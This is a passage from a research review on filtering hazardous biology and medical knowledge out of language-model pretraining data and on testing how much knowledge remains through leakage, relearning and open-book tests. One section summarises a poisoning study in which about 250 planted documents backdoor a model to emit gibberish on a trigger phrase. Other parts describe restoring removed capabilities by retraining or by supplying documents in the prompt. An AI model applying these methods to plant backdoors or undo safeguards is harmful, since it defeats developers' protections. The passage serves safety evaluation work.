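Random flips imitate a filter's mistakes imperfectly because they put back a little text about every medical topic. Real filters tend to repeat the same kind of mistake, so they may leave in nearly everything on one topic and almost nothing on another. Rathi and Radford also found that a classifier with a very aggressive threshold can suppress medical knowledge well, though it weakens other abilities to some extent.

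### Adding leakage to what the model infers

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) give a formula that helps explain why small leaks have such large effects. They trained models on records of chess games. A king is in check on about 7% of boards, and the player must then respond to the threat. They withheld the training signal for a chosen share of these responses, so the models still read every move but were not trained to predict the selected responses.

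They then measured the odds that a model would choose a legal escape over a move that leaves the king in danger. If *s* is the share of responses that stayed in training, the odds in a given position are

odds(*s*) = *s* × odds(1) + (1 − *s*) × odds(0),

where odds(1) belongs to a model trained on all the responses and odds(0) to one trained on none. The formula compares models that are equally good at predicting everything else. It resembles the earlier *R*₀ + *f*(*L*), with odds in place of test scores, since odds(0) is what the model has worked out from the rest of the data.

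In the following made-up example, full training gives odds of 100 to 1 and no training gives 2 to 1.

| Share leaked | Odds of a correct answer | Probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1% | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 5% | 6.9 to 1 | 87% |
| 10% | 11.8 to 1 | 92% |
| 100% | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The odds rise in proportion to the leak, but the probability rises steeply at first and then levels off. A 5% leak provides about 5% of the extra odds and 63% of the extra probability. The same result can therefore look proportional or very steep, depending on whether it is reported as odds or as probability.

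Leakage also matters more relative to inference as a model improves, and it can account for a large part of what a stronger model can do in the target domain. In weak chess models, the odds without any training on checks were about 13% of the fully trained odds, and a 1% leak would raise this only to about 14%. In the better models, the same leak would raise the figure from about 1.5% to 2.5%.

The formula worked well for chess and for the capitals of countries in models with 7 billion parameters. For the capitals, it typically predicted the odds to within about 15%. It fit other skills less well. For five of them, including some in the board game Othello and in chemical notation, typical errors ranged from about 30% to more than a factor of two, and for a skill involving nested brackets the error was more than a factor of five. The researchers got better fits by estimating an extra parameter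 for each skill, so a developer can't assume that the simple version will hold for a new domain.

### How many times a model must see a fact

For a single fact, the natural measure of how much has leaked is how often the fact appears in training. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They mixed paraphrases of them into the training data and tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was about chance with no exposures and rose roughly logarithmically with the number of exposures, so the early ones added the most.

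In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, repeating each item up to 256 times. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of the questions was enough to raise accuracy on three of the test sets. However, the models mostly did no better on other questions from the same tests. They also failed to answer questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, after training on paraphrases of those questions.

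Paraphrased biographies had a stronger effect. The researchers could still extract personal details from a model trained on many paraphrases of a biography. Given only a person's name, the larger model produced more of these details after training on frequent paraphrases than after training on the same number of exact copies. A filter that removes duplicates but leaves different accounts of the same fact may therefore leave the text from which a model learns that fact best.

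The timing of a leak also matters. Models with 1 billion parameters that saw all the inserted text in the first quarter of training no longer remembered it at the end. Those that saw it in the last quarter remembered more than models that saw it throughout. This fits earlier work, summarized in *Facts in Stats* (2025), which found that models learned facts through many small updates that faded unless the facts came up again. In the Deep Ignorance models, a leak in the final annealing phase would probably have mattered more than a leak of the same size early in pretraining.

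Wei and colleagues found that corpus size also matters. With the same number of copies, models remembered the inserted text less well when they trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. The same number of leaked documents can therefore teach a model less in a larger corpus.

#### Exposures in another language

Gaber and colleagues also measured how much an exposure in one language helps a model answer in another. In models with 360 million parameters, an exposure in the other language helped 0.9% as much as a native one for English and Arabic, and 1.9% as much for English and Russian. At 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9%.

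This makes leaks in other languages look less serious, at least for factual questions in English. The Deep Ignorance pretraining data might contain 10 million tokens of target material in other languages, according to the earlier rough estimate. At these rates, those tokens would have the same effect as between 90,000 and 590,000 tokens of English.

But those rates may be too low for French or Spanish. Gaber and colleagues traced the poor transfer between languages to their separate sets of tokens. When they trained a model on two copies of English with entirely different tokens, facts learned in one copy didn't carry over to the other. When they tied half of each token's internal representation to its counterpart, seeing a fact in the other copy taught the model 83% as much as seeing it in the copy being tested. French and Spanish share an alphabet and many word fragments with English, so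 facts may carry over more easily.

### Doses that teach nothing

In some conditions, a model can be trained on a fact thousands of times without learning it. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 70 million parameters on web text mixed with 320,000 invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The models recalled almost nothing from the biographies when these made up 25% or less of the training data, and recall began to climb steadily only above 30%.

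When biographies made up 20% of the data, recall was still near zero even after the researchers extended one run until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

They attribute this to a small model's limited capacity, which training allocates to whatever reduces the overall loss most. General patterns in web text come up constantly, so storing them reduces the loss more than storing one person's birthday. A fact becomes worth storing only when it makes up a large enough share of the data or the model has capacity to spare.

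The theory predicts that the minimum frequency at which a model can learn a fact falls as a power of model size. In experiments, the exponent was about 1.15, so a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare. Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern in three families of public models, using the popularity of Wikipedia pages as a stand-in for how often facts appear in training data.

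These thresholds should be little reassurance to a developer, because they apply to each fact separately, so it matters how leaked material is distributed. With 1.28 million biographies, a model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none. When the researchers kept only 56% of the people, without increasing the total amount of biographical text, recall rose to 40% because each remaining person appeared often enough to cross the threshold. At 62.5%, recall was still near zero.

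Ten thousand leaked documents that each state a different fact may teach a model very little, because it sees each fact only once. If the same number of documents cover only 20 facts, the model sees each fact 500 times on average. An audit that reports only the total number of missed documents can't distinguish these two cases, and systematic filter errors make the second more likely.

How much a model learns also depends on the form of the text. Gu and colleagues condensed the main details of Wikipedia biographies into short entries and added them to the data, keeping the overall share of biographical material fixed. Adding entries equal to 10% of the original biographical text quadrupled the model's performance on the biographies, and adding 30% increased the number of facts learned twentyfold. Leaked tables, study notes or lists of questions and answers could also teach more per token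 than long articles.

Facts in real target knowledge vary in difficulty and appear at very different rates. Gu and colleagues point out that sharp transitions may be harder to see in such mixed data. If many facts cross their thresholds at different points, the overall response will look gradual even though the model learns each fact suddenly. A model with a smooth curve for a whole domain may therefore have learned some facts completely and others not at all.

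### Do larger models need better filters?

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The protein experiments described earlier showed the same trend with size.

The trend with model size depends partly on the measure. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also removed medical text and trained models at four sizes, from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. Filtering raised the loss on medical questions by 1.2 to 1.4 at every size, with no clear trend. Compute slowdown can grow even when the gap in loss stays the same, because larger models need more and more compute for each further improvement.

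Other results suggest that larger models will need stricter filters. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the larger models remembered inserted text after fewer copies, and in Gu and colleagues', the minimum frequency fell as model size increased. Glarou and Jaggi trained their filtered models further on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered models did. This took 130,000 tokens for the smallest model and 100,000 for the largest, although the largest had trained on about nine times as much text. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn from fewer examples, need increasingly extensive filtering.

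These findings can be reconciled because a filtered model can improve even as it falls further behind the unfiltered one, as the protein models did. When Marosi and Antal withheld 90% of the responses to check, models reached a given level of skill only after they had become considerably better at the rest of chess. This delay, measured by performance on the rest of the data, hardly changed between 9.7 million and 3 billion parameters. Larger models usually improve more on the rest of the data, so they are more likely to get past the delay. A filter that misses 10% of the target material may therefore only postpone a skill.

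The same progress lets a model learn the skill from less data later. Chess models that had never trained on responses to check learned them with less than 1% of the tokens that a new model needed, or up to 7.5% counting some preparatory training. They needed fewer tokens as they improved. To test whether this was specific to the missing skill, Marosi and Antal tried to teach the same models an equally difficult rule with scrambled moves, which took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens as the real one.

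Findings still differ on how the number of tokens needed for relearning changes with model size. As a share of pretraining tokens, it fell with size in Rathi and Radford's language models and rose in Maiwald and colleagues' protein models. Some of this difference may arise because the larger language models were trained on more text, while all the protein models were trained on the same amount of data. Even if relearning took the same number of tokens at every size, that number would be a falling share of pretraining for the language models and a constant share for the protein models.

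A reference model is meant to lack the target knowledge, so its own performance on that knowledge matters more than how far it lags behind an unfiltered model. If a developer uses the same filter for a larger model, the gap may grow while the reference model also learns more of the target knowledge.

#### The comparison with data poisoning

Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning as a reason to expect that larger models will need more accurate filters. In a poisoning attack, someone plants documents in the training data to make a model misbehave. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models to produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. About 250 planted documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times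 as much clean text as the smallest. If leaked material worked the same way, a developer who made the corpus ten times as large, with ten times as much target material, would have to raise the filter's recall from 99% to 99.9% to keep the leak's effect the same.

The analogy is loose because all 250 documents taught the same simple response to the same unusual phrase, and the attackers wrote them for that purpose. Leaked documents cover many topics, and their writers weren't trying to teach a model anything. The parts of a body of technical knowledge also depend on one another, so learning one fact is rarely enough to use that knowledge.

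For a simple fact, however, the number of exposures needed may be roughly constant across model sizes. If Gu and colleagues' power law holds and training data grows in proportion to model size, a model ten times as large can learn a fact that appears at about one-fourteenth the frequency in a corpus ten times as large. The required number of exposures would then fall by only about 30%. This estimate is extrapolated from small models trained on invented biographies.

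Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the benefits of scale could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through a filter, or from a few more supplied in a prompt. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters. The largest models in the filtering studies described here have about 7 billion.

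## How to test the finished model for remaining knowledge

Audits and deliberate leaks can only predict what a filtered model will learn. After training, evaluators can measure the model's residual capability, which is everything it can still do in the target domain, whatever the cause. One score is rarely enough, because the same model's results can vary widely between tests.

### Multiple choice and completion

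O'Brien and colleagues gave the Deep Ignorance models two versions of WMDP-Bio. In the multiple-choice version, the prompt contains a question and four options. They used 868 "robust" questions, selected to be hard to guess.

In the completion version, the prompt contains only the question. The evaluator takes each option *a* in turn and calculates how probable the model makes it as the next piece of text:

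score(*a*) = (1/|*a*|) Σ log P(*a*ₜ | question, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁)

The model's answer is the option with the highest score. Dividing by the option's length, |*a*|, keeps short options from scoring higher just because they contain less text to predict. Some questions make no sense if the model can't see the options, such as those with the option "both A and C". The researchers used OpenAI's o3 model to find 197 of these and dropped them, which left 1,076 questions.

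To compare the two versions, an evaluator can calculate how much of the unfiltered model's above-chance score the filtered model keeps:

residual share = (filtered score − chance) ÷ (unfiltered score − chance)

For the model trained with the strong filter, the residual share on multiple choice is (35.37 − 25) ÷ (42.97 − 25), or 58%. Its residual share on completion is zero because it scored slightly below chance.

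| Model | Multiple choice | Residual share | Completion | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 100% | 36.34% | 100% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 58% | 24.44% | None |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 50% | 26.77% | 16% |
| End-to-end weak filter | 35.25% | 57% | 25.74% | 7% |
| Classifier in pretraining, blocklist alone in annealing | 36.75% | 65% | 25.19% | 2% |

By the same measure, Anthropic's filtered model, which scored 30.8%, kept two thirds.

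The two tests rank the filters differently. The weak filter has the lowest score on multiple choice and the highest on completion. The difference in ranking probably means little, because a score on 868 questions has a margin of error of about 3 points, and the filtered models are all within 3 points of one another. The residual shares are even less precise. If the questions are a random sample and the errors in the two scores are independent, the strong filter's 58% on multiple choice could be from about 37% to 78%, and its 0% on completion could be as high as 18%. Even so, the two tests clearly give different results for this model.

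### Why one model can look both half-informed and ignorant

The main reason is probably that multiple choice lets a model compare the options. A model that can rule out one wrong option on every question and guesses among the other three will score 33.3%, only two points below the strong-filter model, without knowing any of the answers. A model that knows 14% of the answers and guesses the rest at random will score about 35%. An evaluator can't tell from the score which of these better describes the strong-filter model.

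Completion tests remove this help, but they also miss some real knowledge, because a model may know an answer and still give a low probability to the test's particular wording. O'Brien and colleagues also tested other open models, including Google's Gemma-3 4B, which scored 52.42% on the robust multiple-choice questions. That was about 9 points above the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model, but the two were almost level on completion (36.15% and 36.34%). Either Gemma knows more biology and the completion test fails to detect it, or Gemma is just better at multiple choice. Until someone finds out which, a chance-level completion score is only moderate evidence of ignorance.

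Chance level is also less exact on the completion version. A model without the knowledge consistently picks the most natural-sounding option rather than choosing at random, so its score could be a little above or below 25%. The two versions also use different sets of questions, so they differ in more than format.

### Shortcuts in multiple-choice questions

Test writers often make the correct answer longer and more carefully worded than the wrong ones. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. That is higher than the strong-filter model's score on the full test (39.91%) and not far below the unfiltered model's (52.79%).

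To find questions that a model could guess, the researchers gave three larger models the answer options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.67% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Memorization probably doesn't explain Llama 3.3's score, since its training data reportedly ends before the test came out. All three models chose correctly on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions. The researchers called these shortcut questions and removed them, leaving 868 robust questions.

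| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

(The paper's tables give slightly different robust scores for the same models. The unfiltered model's ranges from 42.97% to 43.55%.)

The robust questions still contain shortcuts, because a question stayed in the test if any one of the three models got it wrong without seeing it. The published totals imply that, without seeing the questions, Llama 3.3 chose correctly on 33.5% of the robust set, Llama 4 Scout on 28.7% and OLMo 2 on 26.8%. Using these scores instead of 25% as the floor lowers the strong filter's residual share from 58% to between 20% and 53%. The right floor for a reference model is its own score without the questions, which takes almost no extra work to measure.

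Removing the shortcut questions may also have removed some that test real knowledge. The strong-filter model scored 24 points lower than the unfiltered model on the shortcut questions, compared with 8.5 points lower on the robust ones. Filtering should have made little difference to the shortcut questions if the shortcuts needed no biology. One of the removed questions asks what an enzyme does in influenza viruses, and only one option describes something these viruses do. A model that knows some virology can pick that option without reading the question. Reporting scores on both the shortcut and robust questions is therefore worthwhile.

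#### Practice with the format

A filtered model might also score lower because the filter removed many biology quizzes, leaving it with less practice at answering such questions, whatever it knows. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training the unfiltered and weak-filter models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from the training portion of MMLU, after running the blocklist over them. Both models' annealing data had already included millions of instruction examples, many of them multiple choice. The extra training raised the unfiltered model's robust score by 2.07 points and the weak-filter model's by 1.96. The gap between them stayed just under 10 points, so lack of practice doesn't explain it.

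This check explains less about why the filtered model scores above 25%. Practice raised the model's residual share from 48% to 53%, although it wasn't intended to teach any target knowledge. The residual share therefore partly measures skill at taking tests.

A failed experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the target papers with false information, then mixed the results into the annealing data of filtered models. They hoped this would make the models harder to retrain, but it often raised the models' scores on the target tests. False text should not teach correct answers. The researchers suspect that it made the models more familiar with biological language, and so better at exploiting hints in the questions.

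### Few-shot prompts

A few-shot prompt puts some solved examples before the test question. The examples show the model what kind of answer to give, which can bring out knowledge that a bare question doesn't. O'Brien and colleagues used 16 questions and answers from outside the test, and the filtered models still scored lower than the unfiltered one.

The examples in the prompt can also give away information. If one of them names the family a virus belongs to, the model may use that to answer a later question about the virus. An evaluator can check for this by running the test again with examples from an unrelated subject, such as history. If these raise the score as much as the original examples did, the original examples probably helped the model with the format.

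The researchers also used 32 questions from outside the test to look for changes to the models' internal activations that would raise their scores. These changes worked surprisingly well on multiple choice but not on completion. If the changes had uncovered stored facts, completion scores would probably have risen too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the models had instead picked up general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

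### Open-ended answers

Free-response questions give a model no options to compare, and they let evaluators read its mistakes. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford tested their 1.8-billion-parameter medical models on free-response health questions that people commonly search for online. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was relevant, coherent and correct.

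On two multiple-choice medical exams, the document-filtered and token-filtered models all scored near chance, although the document-filtered model did somewhat better on one of them. The difference was much clearer when the models had to write their own answers. The token-filtered models answered correctly between a tenth and a twentieth as often as the unfiltered model, while document filtering reduced correct answers by less.

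Their answers to a question about how adults get botulism show what the exam scores hide:

- The unfiltered model blamed food contaminated with *Clostridium botulinum*, which is correct.
- The document-filtered model blamed contaminated food too, but named the wrong bacteria, including salmonella.
- One token-filtered model blamed bullying, peer pressure and social media.
- The other token-filtered model described botulism as the result of cell division.

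The document-filtered model's answers clearly linked botulism to food and correctly gave blood thinners as a treatment for a clot in an artery, but they described diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, as a shortage of insulin. Such partial knowledge could easily come from brief medical passages in documents that the filter kept. Its effect on a multiple-choice score depends on the wrong options. "Contaminated food" would be easy to choose over "insect bites", but not over a more specific answer that also involves food.

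These are only a few answers, and the judge can make mistakes. Evaluators also need to know that the model can answer ordinary questions, since an incoherent model would fail any test. Rathi and Radford checked this with instructions unrelated to medicine, and all the models did about equally well. The Deep Ignorance models had no formal instruction tuning, so an evaluator would have to tune them on data that had passed the same filter before running a test like this.

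### Relearning tests

A relearning test can also detect knowledge that a model has but doesn't show, which all the tests so far miss. Further training on target text should bring back stored knowledge faster than it teaches new knowledge.

The shape of the learning curve can therefore be more useful than its starting point. Rathi and Radford compared their filtered models with one whose medical knowledge had been suppressed after training by RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representations of the target. The unlearned model's initial medical loss was three times that of the best token-filtered model, so it appeared to have much less medical knowledge. But its loss fell steeply within a few training steps, while the filtered models improved gradually.

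#### The Deep Ignorance result

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on the target papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. This was a demanding test because the questions in WMDP-Bio come from the same collection of papers. The longest run in the earlier studies they used for comparison was 3,000 steps.

All the models improved, but the filtered ones still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model at the end. Models that had learned the material and then undergone circuit breaking, another method of suppressing knowledge after training, returned to about the unfiltered model's level after much less training.

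The researchers also trained the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to the target. The circuit-broken models recovered again, but the filtered models' scores did not change. This is better evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, since the unrelated text could not have taught that knowledge to any of the models.

Neither result rules out leakage. Leaked knowledge isn't suppressed, so there is no reason to expect unrelated training to bring it out. And a model that had learned, say, a tenth of the target material from leaks might still need a lot of training to learn the rest.

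#### Models that know neighboring subjects

A model can also relearn quickly because it already knows the surrounding subject. This probably helps explain why the chess and protein models described earlier needed so little training.

Shilov and colleagues offer some evidence on how much this matters. They trained each of their Wikipedia models on a mix of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model did.

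| Model | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Biology articles removed | 325 | 85 million |
| Biology and related subjects removed | 350 | 92 million |

Removing medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well slowed recovery by only 25 steps, or 8%. The wider filter probably also removed some leaked biology, which should have slowed recovery too, so the effect of neighboring knowledge alone may have been even smaller. But these models had only 254 million parameters, and larger ones may make better use of related knowledge.

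A generally weak model may relearn slowly for reasons unrelated to the target. Shilov and colleagues faced this problem because their gradient-masked model was slightly worse at general text than the filtered models. They compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the point where those models did as poorly on general text as the masked model. Evaluators can use the same control for an over-filtered reference model.

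A reference model that leaks enough may also be hard to distinguish from an unlearned one by its time to full recovery. Among Rathi and Radford's largest models, the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as the unlearned one to match the unfiltered model, while the best token-filtered model needed 13 times as many.

#### Testing on facts left out of the training

Deeb and Roger (2024) object in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that relearning speed has no reliable baseline. A reference model can provide that baseline for an unlearned model, but evaluators testing the reference model itself usually have no cleaner model to compare it with.

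Deeb and Roger instead train the model on some of the target facts and test it on others that can't be inferred from them. For example, learning when one set of historical events took place shouldn't reveal the years of a different set. If the score on the untaught facts rises well above chance, the model must have known them already. They divided the facts into five groups of 157, trained on four groups and tested on the fifth. For facts from pretraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same training.

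A control experiment used randomly generated birthdays, which a model could not know unless it was taught them. After training on four of the five groups of birthdays, a model scored at most 31.2% on the fifth. With so few questions, the best of several runs could easily score a few points above the 25% chance level by luck.

An ignorant reference model should behave like that control. If its score on untaught target facts rises much more than the control's, it has stored some of them without showing it. The method works for separate facts such as dates and names but not for skills, because practicing one part of a skill usually helps with the rest. Deeb and Roger also point out that it could miss facts that are hidden separately from one another in a model.

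The score after relearning is a better measure than the gain. If one model rises from 26% to 40% and another from 35% to 42%, the first gains twice as much, but the second has the higher final score. For this reason, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) recommends comparing accuracy on held-out questions after relearning.

The format of the training text also affects relearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models recovered forgotten answers after training on text with the same format but about different people or things. Text about the same people or things in a different format did not have this effect. An evaluator who sees a score rise after relearning should also train a fresh copy of the model on harmless questions in the same format. A large rise from these questions suggests suppressed knowledge in an unlearned model, but in a reference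 model, which has had nothing suppressed, it more likely means that the model has become better at the test.

Relearning can restore the whole capability, as Maiwald and colleagues found with their protein models. An evaluator should therefore run these tests on a copy of the reference model and discard the copy afterwards.

### Putting the answer in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues also made a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of target papers. They asked it to avoid making the correct answer the longest. The closed-book prompt contained only the question and options, while the open-book prompt also included the abstract, which gave the answer.

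The filtered models scored near chance on closed-book questions, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included a relevant passage. This is a safety concern because someone could give a filtered model the missing documents through a search tool. The open-book scores are not evidence that the filter failed, however, because a model can answer from a passage without having learned the material in training.

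The open-book version is still a useful control. It showed that the filtered models could read biological text and handle the question format, so a lack of either skill doesn't explain their near-chance closed-book scores. A reference model that also fails the open-book version may have lost too much background knowledge to understand the abstract. Lost background knowledge could also explain why the filtered models scored slightly below the unfiltered one on the open-book version, though the unfiltered model could also use what it remembered.

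### Matching results to causes

Test-taking skill probably explains much of the strong-filter model's 58% residual share. The model scored at chance when the answer options were removed, and larger models could beat chance on the robust questions without reading them. But the completion test is not sensitive enough to rule out some leaked or inferred knowledge. Over-filtering seems to have been mild. The model scored 43.21% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against the unfiltered model's 44.92%, so it kept 91% of that model's above-chance score.

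Breaking the results down by topic could help find leaks, because filters tend to miss the same kinds of documents. WMDP-Bio covers six topics, so the robust set has about 145 questions per topic on average. With so few questions, a topic's score would have to stand out by 8 points or more to be worth investigating.

The table gives the pattern to expect from each cause on its own. Real models will often show a mixture.

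| Test | Leakage | Inference | Test-taking skill | Over-filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Above chance, perhaps only on some topics | Above chance where related knowledge helps | Above chance, even without the question text | Low on harmless related subjects too |
| Completion and open-ended answers | Some arbitrary details correct, such as names and numbers | General principles correct, arbitrary details wrong | Near chance | Confused about related subjects |
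| Practice on harmless questions in the same format | Little change | Little change | Score rises | Little change |
| Relearning | Fast on the leaked topics | Fast wherever the model knows related subjects | Early rise, no larger than from practice on harmless questions | Slow, including on related subjects |
| Answer in the prompt | Close to the unfiltered model | Close to the unfiltered model | Close to the unfiltered model | Below the unfiltered model |
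| New model trained with higher recall | Score falls | Score changes little if related material stays in | Score changes little | Related subjects suffer more if the filter also removes more harmless text |

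## How an imperfect reference biases the comparison, in both directions

A reference model with known faults can still be useful if the evaluator knows which way they bias the comparison. Leaked material raises the reference's score on target tests, so an unlearned model appears to have forgotten more than it has. Over-filtering lowers the reference's score, so the unlearned model appears to have forgotten less than it has.

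### The bias formula

An ideal reference would lack the target knowledge and nothing else. Call its score on a target test *R*₀, which includes whatever it can infer or guess. A real reference gains *f* points from leaked material and loses *c* points to over-filtering, so it scores

*R* = *R*₀ + *f* − *c*.

If the unlearned model scores *U*, the evaluator wants to know *U* − *R*₀ but can only measure

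*U* − *R* = (*U* − *R*₀) − *f* + *c*.

Two invented cases show what this does to a verdict.

| | Ideal reference | Leakage adds | Over-filtering costs | Real reference | Unlearned model | Measured gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky reference | 26% | 8 points | 0 | 34% | 34% | 0 | 8 points |
| Over-filtered reference | 31% | 0 | 5 points | 26% | 31% | 5 points | 0 |

In the first case, removal looks complete although the unlearned model still has 8 points' worth of target knowledge. In the second, an ideal reference would score 31% by educated guessing, but the real one lacks the background knowledge to rule out wrong options. It therefore scores lower, which makes a clean removal look like a failure.

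Each error can also mislead the developer about what to remove. Yoon and colleagues recommend that unlearning preserve any capability the reference has, and they treat a capability that only the unlearned model has as a sign of remaining influence. If the reference is leaky, a developer following the first rule preserves leaked target knowledge. If it is over-filtered, a developer following the second removes harmless knowledge. When the target is hazardous, the leaky reference is more dangerous because developers stop looking for knowledge that seems to be gone.

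If the evaluator can put limits on *f* and *c*, they can calculate a range for the true gap, which is the measured gap plus *f* minus *c*. Suppose leakage raises the reference model's score by 0 to 3 points and over-filtering lowers it by at most 1. A measured gap of 2 points then means a true gap of between 1 and 5. The range can be wide in practice. The strong-filter Deep Ignorance model scored about 35% on the robust multiple-choice questions, about 10 points above chance. An unlearned model with the same score could have up to 10 points' worth of remaining knowledge if leaks explain the whole excess, or none if test-taking skill does.

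#### When the errors cancel

A reference can be both leaky and over-filtered, and the overall gap may then be right by luck. For example, a filter might miss material about viruses and remove too much about toxins.

| Questions | Ideal reference | Real reference | Unlearned model | Measured gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viruses | 31% | 36% | 36% | 0 | 5 points |
| Toxins | 31% | 26% | 31% | 5 points | 0 |
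| Average | 31% | 31% | 33.5% | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |

The average is correct, but a developer who looked at the individual topics would work on toxins when all the remaining knowledge is about viruses. Errors that cancel on one test also may not cancel on another. Background knowledge helps less when a model can't see the answer options, so switching to a completion test might shrink *c* and leave *f* roughly unchanged.

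### Relearning speed

Leakage gives the reference a head start in a relearning test. Suppose an ideal reference needs 300 steps to reach the unfiltered model's level, a leaky one needs 150, and the unlearned model needs 100. The unlearned model relearns three times as fast as the ideal reference but only 1.5 times as fast as the leaky one, a difference an evaluator might attribute to chance.

Rathi and Radford's document-filtered model recovered medical knowledge only a little more slowly than their unlearned model, while their best token-filtered model took far longer. An evaluator who used only the document-filtered model as a reference could have concluded that the unlearned model had lost most of its medical knowledge.

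Over-filtering has the opposite effect, because a model that lacks the surrounding subject has more to learn. The effect was small in Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, where removing related subjects in addition to biology barely slowed recovery. On this limited evidence, leakage is the bigger threat to relearning comparisons.

### TOFU's forget quality

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the full set, then tried to remove what it had learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Their reference is another copy of the pretrained model, fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. Training the reference from scratch was unnecessary because no pretraining data could have included information about the invented authors.

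The truth ratio for each question about a removed author is the average probability the model gives to five wrong answers, divided by the probability it gives to a reworded correct answer, with an adjustment for length. A model that retains the answer will have a low ratio. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with the reference's by measuring the largest vertical distance between their cumulative curves. The test's p-value is the "forget quality", and a high value means the test detected no difference between the two models.

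If the reference had seen some of the answers, its ratios would be lower. An unlearned model that still favored the right answers would then get a better forget quality, and a clean model would get a worse one. The clean model's penalty grows with the number of questions. Suppose leakage shifts the reference's curve 0.15 away from a clean model's. With 40 questions (2 authors), the p-value is about 0.77 and the clean model passes. With the same shift and 400 questions (20 authors), the p-value is about 0.0002 and the clean model fails.

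Small tests, by contrast, miss real differences. *TULIP* (2026) applies the same measure to a benchmark of invented contracts, where the material to forget is 20 questions about one sales contract. With so few questions, the curves have to be about 0.45 apart for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

An early draft of TOFU shows how a reference could learn about removed authors from permitted ones. GPT-4 wrote the profiles, and in a trial set of 50 authors it gave most of them birth years between 1970 and 1980 and filled their book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers". A model trained on some of these authors could have guessed a good deal about the others. Even an ideal reference could make such guesses, so they would have raised *R*₀ and narrowed the gap between the reference and the original model. Maini and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing each author's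 attributes in advance.

*R*₀ is well above zero even in the final version. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) reports that a 7-billion-parameter reference scored 0.40 on questions about removed authors, while the original model scored 0.99. These are ROUGE-L scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer. Maini and colleagues found that the same kind of model scored 0.36 before it had seen any TOFU authors, so most of the 0.40 probably comes from ordinary phrasing and words repeated from the question.

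One method in the same results ruined the model, which scored 0.00 both for overlap on the removed authors and for general usefulness. The method's forget quality was 0.016, which is poor but more than 40 times that of any of the six gentler methods listed with it. Forget quality is therefore hard to interpret without a separate measure of usefulness, however good the reference is.

#### Comparing everything the models might say

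The result also depends on which wording of the correct answer the test uses. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, report forget quality as a base-10 logarithm, where zero is perfect. One unlearned model's score improved from −20.7 to −5.0, yet the model still repeated answers word for word from the material it was supposed to forget. When the test used the original answers instead of reworded ones, its score fell to −31.

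They propose a measure called FADE, which samples answers from both models and checks how probable each model finds the other's:

FADE = KL(reference ‖ unlearned) + KL(unlearned ‖ reference).

In their TOFU experiments, no unlearning method came close to the reference by this measure, and two of the five moved further away as unlearning went on. A model that was never trained on facts about an author gives plausible guesses, for instance that the author's father is a dermatologist or a photographer, whereas the unlearned models tended to refuse, repeat one word or write gibberish.

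FADE is harder to game than a fixed list of answers, but it depends even more on the reference because it treats all of the reference's outputs as correct behavior. Suppose a leak has taught the reference one answer, so it gives that answer 90% probability, while a clean unlearned model gives it 5%. If the models all spread the remaining probability across other answers in the same proportions, FADE for that question is about 4.4 for the clean model and zero for a model that also gives the leaked answer 90%.

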